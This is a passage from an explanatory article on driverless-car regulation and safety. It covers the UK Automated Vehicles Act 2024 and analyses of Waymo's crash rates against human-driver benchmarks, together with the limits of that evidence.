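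Koopman worries that a company could have one remote person supervise perhaps ten cars and call them all Level 2 to avoid the rules for driverless vehicles. The supervisor would struggle to stay vigilant, as a Level 2 driver does, and could give each car only a tenth of their attention. Koopman proposes that regulators treat any car whose motion a remote person can influence as an autonomous vehicle, whatever level its maker claims.

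### The British legal test

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids part of this problem, because a car does not legally count as driving itself while anyone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, whether from the driver's seat or from a distant office.

The Act distinguishes two kinds of feature. A "user-in-charge" feature needs someone in the car who is in a position to drive. While it is on, that person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but must take over after a transition demand and becomes responsible again once the transition period ends. A "no user in charge" feature needs no such person. Instead, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

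These categories do not correspond exactly to the SAE levels. A Level 3 feature needs a user in charge. A Level 4 feature might also have one in a private car, but would normally have none in a robotaxi. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### How often driverless cars crash

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which publishes its crash data online. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

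Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It compares them with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same types of road, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The counts below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

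| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also does not count a crash in this category until it has obtained the police report, and a few missing reports could change such a small count.

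The IIHS study is an independent check on an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from the federal data and found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers in the same places. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The two analyses count different crashes and use different benchmarks, so they agree much better on the direction of the effect than on its size in a particular city.

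IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one car turns across another's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This method cannot show whether driverless cars or human drivers crash less often. It also relies on a language model to classify the written reports, and the model's crash types matched the structured data 74% of the time. Jang's checks suggest that such errors cannot explain the single-vehicle result, but they leave some doubt about the turning crashes.

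Jang also found that companies record driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, while Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, entered a code for remote operation. Tesla now uses the same code when a remote operator is actually driving. A count of remote-driving crashes across companies based on that code would therefore include many in which nobody was driving.

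### Empty seats and rear-end crashes

A driverless car has at least one fewer person to injure, and 52% of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car. Among crashes that met Jang's severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven cars. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in the share of crashes with injuries.

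Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The similar reductions in airbag and injury crashes support this. Empty seats probably make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they cannot account for most of the reduction in crashes.

The reduction in crashes is smallest where the automation has least influence. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are 96% below the human benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it and account for 88 of its 183 injury crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Most of the remaining rear-end crashes therefore involve a person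 failing to stop behind a driverless car. Driverless cars may contribute to some of these crashes if they brake more abruptly than people do, though Jang found no sign of it.

### What the figures leave out

Waymo's comparison excludes motorways because its cars have driven too few miles on them, so it provides no evidence that a Level 4 car can deal safely with a blinded camera at 108 km/h. It also counts only crashes involving contact with the Waymo car. If a badly chosen minimal risk condition left a robotaxi stopped in its lane, two other cars could collide while avoiding it, and the comparison would not count that crash. It also omits violations without a collision, such as passing the school bus.

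Waymo has also driven too few miles to support a firm conclusion about deaths. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles on comparable streets, they would have about 2.7 fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet that was no safer would have about a 1 in 15 chance of having none.

The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars. A sober driver in a new car is harder to beat, and no one has good mileage data for such drivers. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re that Waymo cites, Waymo's injury claims over 25 million miles were 92% below those of all human-driven vehicles and 90% below those of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

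The data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars, with nobody ready to take over, crash less often than the average driver on city streets. They do not show that removing the driver made the cars safer, because Waymo's cars also differ from Level 2 cars in their sensors, maps, maintenance and remote staff. Separating these effects would require comparing the same software on the same streets with and without a supervising driver, but Waymo's published comparison covers only driverless miles.
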